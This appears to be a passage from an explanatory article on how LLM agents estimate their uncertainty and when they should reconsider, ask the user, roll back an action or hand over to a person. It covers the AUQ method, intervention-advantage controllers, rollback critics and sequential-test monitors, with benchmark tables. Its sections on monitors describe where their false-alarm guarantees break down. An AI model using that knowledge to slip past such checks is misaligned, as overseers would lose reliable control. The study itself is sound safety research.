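The researchers call AUQ a dual-process system, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Each step goes as follows:

1. The model proposes an action, states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and explains in writing what it is unsure about.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, 0.85 by default, the software carries out the action.
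3. If not, the model gets its own explanation back with an instruction to address those doubts. It makes three parallel attempts and can revise each one up to three times.
4. The software chooses among the attempts by a vote weighted by confidence, and carries out the winner.
5. The action, the observation, the final confidence and the explanation all go into the history.

The score of action a in the vote is

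S(a) = (1/N) · Σ c_k, summed over the attempts that chose a

where N is the number of attempts and c_k is the confidence of attempt k. If two attempts choose the kitchen with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and one chooses the hall with 0.95, the kitchen wins by 0.57 to 0.32.

When the agent can see only its five most recent steps and the winning score is still below the threshold, it reads the whole history and reconsiders once more. The method relies on the model becoming more careful after reading its doubts from earlier steps. The software doesn't force it to act on them.

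One ALFWorld task was to examine a bowl with a desk lamp. The ordinary agent found the bowl on a desk, but the lamp was somewhere else. It repeatedly picked up the bowl, examined it and put it back until it ran out of steps. Its confidence never fell below 0.65. AUQ began the same way, but at its fourth action it gave a confidence of 0.80 and noted that the lamp was missing and that looking at the desk again was unlikely to help. Its three attempts proposed three different actions, so the agent chose the one with the highest confidence, which was to search a shelf. It later found the lamp on a dresser and finished after about ten actions.

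### Gains on two benchmarks

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, out of 140 on each benchmark.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6 | 29.3 |
| Agent told to check every action | 66.4 | 33.4 |
| Majority vote over six samples per step | 69.5 | 37.1 |
| AUQ, doubts in the history only | 65.7 | 31.4 |
| AUQ, reconsideration only | 72.9 | 38.6 |
| AUQ, both | 74.3 | 42.9 |

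Reconsideration accounts for most of the improvement. Keeping doubts in the history solved only about three more tasks per benchmark on its own. A plain majority vote achieved more than half of AUQ's gain, so much of that gain may come from sampling several actions rather than from the written doubts.

On ALFWorld, AUQ solved 20 tasks that the ordinary agent had failed, but failed 5 that the ordinary agent had solved. In one of the five, the AUQ agent correctly identified a pen, but slightly low confidence made it reconsider whether the pen was a pencil. It then went to look in a drawer and ran out of steps.

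Storing the doubts improved calibration more than it improved success. When the lowest confidence in a run was used as the forecast for the whole run, the calibration error on ALFWorld was 0.255 for the ordinary agent, 0.104 with doubts in the history and 0.093 with the full system. Confidence at the final step had an AUROC of 0.968 for AUQ, but it was already 0.913 for the ordinary agent. The final step may reveal the outcome, so a baseline that only counts steps would have been a useful comparison here too.

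Zhang, Choubey and colleagues also added AUQ to a system that writes research reports. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall score rose from 50.62 to 51.97 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the reports, so this small gain is hard to interpret.

### How often the agent reconsidered

A further ALFWorld test varied the threshold. In these runs the agent could see its full history.

| Threshold | Tasks solved | Steps reconsidered | Reconsiderations that raised confidence |
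|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 87.1% | 35.2% | 95.0% |
| 0.85 | 87.9% | 35.5% | 95.7% |
| 0.90 | 92.1% | 77.3% | 92.7% |
| 0.95 | 90.0% | 82.8% | 91.5% |

The researchers recommend a threshold of about 0.90, at which the agent reconsiders more than three quarters of its steps, not just the difficult ones. The share probably jumps between 0.85 and 0.90 because the agent tends to state its confidence in round figures, so a small change in the threshold can add many steps at once. At the higher threshold, the agent solved six more tasks and reconsidered about twice as many times.

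Zhang, Choubey and colleagues say an ALFWorld run with AUQ uses about 1.4 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent's, but argue that AUQ still uses fewer tokens per solved task. That would require the success rate to rise by more than 40% in relative terms. In the main ALFWorld results it rose by 17%, so each solved task would take about 20% more tokens. The true figure may be higher, because their published count of extra model calls closely matches the number of reconsidered steps and so seems to leave out the parallel attempts.

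Extra attempts can still save time or money when actions are slow or expensive. A research agent may wait several seconds for a web page, so avoiding five useless searches can make up for the time it spends reconsidering.

### Same risk, different best action

A confidence threshold is appropriate only if intervening is worthwhile whenever the risk is high enough. Suppose two runs each have a 40% risk of failure, success is worth 1 and failure 0, and asking the user a question subtracts 0.05. If the answer would raise the chance of success to 90% in the first run and change nothing in the second, asking is worthwhile only in the first, but both runs fall on the same side of the threshold.

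| | Value of continuing | Value of asking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the answer can help | 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 | +0.25 |
| Run the answer can't help | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 | −0.05 |

The last column is the *intervention advantage*, the expected utility of intervening minus the expected utility of continuing:

A_i(h_t) = E[U | intervention i, h_t] − E[U | continue, h_t]

U is the utility of the outcome after all costs, and h_t is the history so far. The agent should ask in the first run and continue in the second, but any rule based only on the 40% risk would treat both runs the same way.

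In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow analysed a simpler case in which a risk threshold is the right rule. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and always 0.3 for declining to answer, a system should decline whenever its risk of error is above 30%. The rule works because declining has the same value every time, whereas during an agent's run, the value of asking a question or handing over the task depends on what has already happened.

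In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by replaying ALFWorld runs to a chosen point and trying three options from the same state: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. They trained programs on these outcomes to choose an option using only the history. They scored each program by its *regret*, the average utility it lost compared with the best option at each point.

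A program trained to predict failure had a regret of 0.513, while one trained to predict the utility of a handover had a regret of 0.094 with the same inputs and the same type of decision rule. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%, so a high risk score indicated a problem but gave almost no guidance on whether to hand over or quit.

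A standard correction reduced the calibration error of the agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on the score did not improve. This kind of correction keeps the scores in the same order, so a threshold can only split the cases in ways that were already possible with the original scores.

Knowing the intervention advantage isn't quite enough either when the agent can also quit. If continuing has a value of −1 and handing over has a value of −0.2, handing over has an advantage of 0.8, but quitting is better than both because its value is 0. Programs that estimated the values of both continuing and handing over had the lowest regret in the main test, at 0.069.

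These results come from a favourable setting, with an idealised expert and an environment that could be replayed exactly. Exact replay is impossible for most work with real customers. The gains were also small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the only available intervention was to have the same model check its answer.

### Questions to the user

Asking is most useful when only the user has the missing information. Searching won't reveal which March report the user meant, for example, but a question about a fact in a database may annoy a user who doesn't know the answer. Lin and colleagues describe a rule in which the agent picks the question with the largest expected information gain about what the user wants, and asks it only if that gain outweighs the disruption to the user. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a separate model decides whether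 to ask. Its instructions allow one short question about the user's intent and forbid questions about data that the agent's tools could retrieve.

A less informative question can be more valuable. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the user meant the 2026 report, and has no idea whether the user wants an email when the job is done. Asking about the email would yield 1 bit, and asking about the year only 0.47 bits. Moving the wrong report loses all of the task's value, while a wrong guess about the email loses perhaps 0.02 of it. Before accounting for the interruption, asking about the year is therefore worth 0.10 and asking about the email 0.01.

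To choose correctly, the agent has to estimate how well it would do without an answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) does this by listing possible interpretations of a request, each with a weight:

value of acting now = Σ_n w_n · G(a, θ_n)

Here w_n is the weight of interpretation θ_n, and G is the model's estimate of the reward for action a if that interpretation is correct. In the March example, the formula gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If interrupting the user reduces the reward by 0.05, the agent should ask unless it is more than 95% sure of the year. An agent overconfident about the user's meaning will ask too rarely, and the formula can't correct this because it uses the same overconfident weights.

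### Rolling back an action

An agent can also undo a doubtful action and try again. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the critic, to predict from each step whether a run would fail. When the predicted risk was above 60%, the software undid the latest action, restored the environment and let the agent retry, up to three times per run. The critic separated failing runs from successful ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.94, though its test steps came from only 21 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with and without rollback.

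| Agent | HotpotQA, no critic | HotpotQA, rollback | ALFWorld, no critic | ALFWorld, rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 16.1 | 16.6 |

For MiniMax on HotpotQA, rollback was a disaster. The effect depends on three rates: p, the share of tasks the agent fails without help; r, the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes; and d, the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

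p · r − (1 − p) · d

and the intervention helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d).

In a pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, p was 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. These values put the break-even failure rate at about 82%, just below p, and the formula correctly predicted a small improvement. The estimate of d is rough because the agent normally solved only about five of the 50 tasks. By contrast, AUQ recovered 20 of the ordinary agent's 51 failures on ALFWorld and lost 5 of its 89 successes, which gives a break-even failure rate of only about 12%. Some outcomes would have changed in a simple rerun, so none of the rates measures the effect of the intervention alone.

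The critic's accuracy mattered less than how the agent reacted to being interrupted. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a perfect failure predictor would have added only 4 to 8 percentage points. The interventions were also crude, either undoing one action or adding a general warning, without explaining what was wrong. When an error stays hidden for many steps, as in Hu and colleagues' desktop runs, undoing only the latest action leaves the original mistake in place.

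Specific advice can do much better. In *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026), a model trained to advise a coding agent raised the number of tasks solved from 15 to 22 out of 50. It turned eight failures into successes and one success into a failure. A rival adviser intervened more often, 284 times against 242, but turned only one failure into a success and six successes into failures. The researchers judged 109 of the better adviser's interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. They considered only what was known before each intervention, so that bad advice wouldn't be rated helpful just because the run happened to go well afterward.

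### Handing over before an irreversible action

A rollback can restore a file from a copy but can't unsend an email, so the agent may do better to let a person decide before it takes an irreversible action.

Suppose an agent is about to overwrite some files and has an 80% chance of having chosen the right ones. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, going ahead is worth 0.8. Handing the choice to a person to check would catch any mistake but reduce the value by 0.1, so it is worth 0.9. Once the agent has overwritten the files, the risk of failure is still 20%, but a check can no longer repair anything, so handing over is worth only 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. This makes handing over 0.1 worse than not doing so, when before the overwrite it was 0.1 better.

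Waiting can also be useful, because a later observation may settle the doubt without extra work. Lin and colleagues therefore treat the decision as an *optimal stopping* problem, in which an agent weighs what it could learn by waiting against what it could lose. It makes sense for a coding agent to run all the harmless checks first and make the decision just before a command that can't be undone.

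An agent that hands over at the right moments can succeed more often with less help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested two controllers on 300 new tasks, using the stronger model GPT-5.4 to take over. A controller triggered by the risk of failure handed over 48% of runs, and 37% of all runs succeeded. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35% of runs, and 45% of all runs succeeded. The test did not examine irreversible actions separately, where timing should matter even more.

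AUQ uses one threshold for every kind of action. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues suggest varying it with the stakes, but their paper has the direction reversed. An irreversible action needs a higher threshold, so that the agent reconsiders more readily. Even with that correction, a threshold doesn't help when the agent is confident but wrong. In Lin and colleagues' household games, the agents' mean confidence at their first wrong step was close to AUQ's default threshold.

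A fixed rule about permissions avoids this problem because it doesn't use confidence. For example, the software could require the user's approval for any command that moves or deletes files. Gemini CLI would have had to stop before its first `move`, however certain it was that the folder existed. But such a rule also interrupts the user for many harmless commands, and people who approve dozens of requests in a row may stop reading them.

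### False alarms in repeated checks

A check that works well once can be a nuisance when it runs at every step. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 steps is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

In real runs the figure could be anywhere from 5%, if the checks always give the same result, to 100%, if no two checks ever raise a false alarm in the same run. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of steps, which allows each check a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. This keeps the total at or below 5% however the checks depend on each other, but it makes each check much less sensitive and requires knowing or capping the number of steps in advance.

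*Sequential tests* let a monitor look at every step and still limit the total chance of a false alarm. *Learn then Bet* (2026) applies one based on betting to simple yes-or-no monitors, such as whether the agent has repeated its last action. The idea is to bet imaginary money that something is wrong, and to intervene only when the winnings are large. One version starts with 1 unit and updates it after each step:

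W_t = W_{t−1} · [1 + b · (X_t − p₀)]

W_t is the money after step t, b sets the size of the bet, X_t is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 if it doesn't, and p₀ is the highest rate at which the monitor fires in healthy runs. With p₀ = 0.05 and b = 4, the money is multiplied by 4.8 when the monitor fires and by 0.8 when it stays quiet. In a healthy run the average factor is

0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1

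so the bet makes no profit on average. A fair or losing bet that starts with 1 unit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20 units. If the system intervenes only at 20 units, at most 5% of healthy runs suffer an intervention, however long they last.

Alarms on the first two steps bring the money to 23 units, above the 20 needed to intervene. If the first ten steps pass without an alarm, only 0.11 units are left, and it then takes four alarms in a row to reach 20. The test is therefore slow to react when a run goes wrong late.

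This guarantee holds even if the steps are dependent, as long as the chance of an alarm at each step of a healthy run never exceeds p₀, whatever happened earlier in the run. Agents can easily break this condition, because a healthy agent that has just repeated a failed request may well repeat it again. If the chance of another alarm is then 40%, the average factor at that step is 2.4, and the money grows even though nothing is wrong. The developer could raise p₀ to cover the worst case, but detection would be slower.

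Other methods, including the standard form of *conformal prediction*, assume that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent's steps violate this assumption because each step depends on the history. Treating whole runs as exchangeable is more reasonable, but a new model or a new type of task can break that assumption too. There is also little data on late steps because few runs reach them. Once a monitor is in use, its interventions change the later part of each run, so new data no longer show what would have happened without it.

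Even a valid test limits only how often the system intervenes without cause. *Learn then Bet* does not cover the effect of the intervention, which depends on the application.

### Self-review without outside evidence

When AUQ reconsiders an action, the same model proposes the action, flags it as uncertain and judges the new version. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues whose title states the main objection: "Large language models cannot self-correct reasoning yet". A model that gets a problem wrong for lack of knowledge often can't detect its mistake for the same reason. Sinha and colleagues found a similar problem in the running-sum task, where thinking models made new arithmetic errors while checking old totals.

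AUQ's own results support this objection. Reconsidering raised the agent's confidence more than 90% of the time at every threshold, so a rise is weak evidence that the new action is better. Confidence often rose more in failed runs than in successful ones, partly because successful runs tended to start near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. But the paper also reports cases of what it calls *delusional confirmation*, in which the agent began with justified doubts, invented a plausible explanation and became very sure of a wrong plan. The inflated confidence then went into the history, where it could mislead later steps.

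They reply that self-review fails when it has no clear target. An agent told to check every action solved 66.4% of the ALFWorld tasks, while one that was shown its own doubts and reconsidered only doubtful actions solved 72.9%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second agent also made three parallel attempts. Its advantage over a majority vote of six samples is smaller, at 3.4 points, or about five tasks.

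In the search for the desk lamp, the agent had already observed in its environment that the lamp wasn't on the desk, and reconsidering only made it use that observation. The method may therefore work best when the history contains the relevant fact but the agent has neglected it. It may not help when the fact is missing, as when a command fails without a visible error.

Another reply is to give the reviewer new evidence. In CRITIC, a 2023 method by Gou and colleagues, a model uses external tools to check its answers before revising them. A coding agent can do the same by running its program against tests. The check needs to cover the point in doubt. For example, a test suite that never opens the archive won't reveal that it contains the wrong March report.
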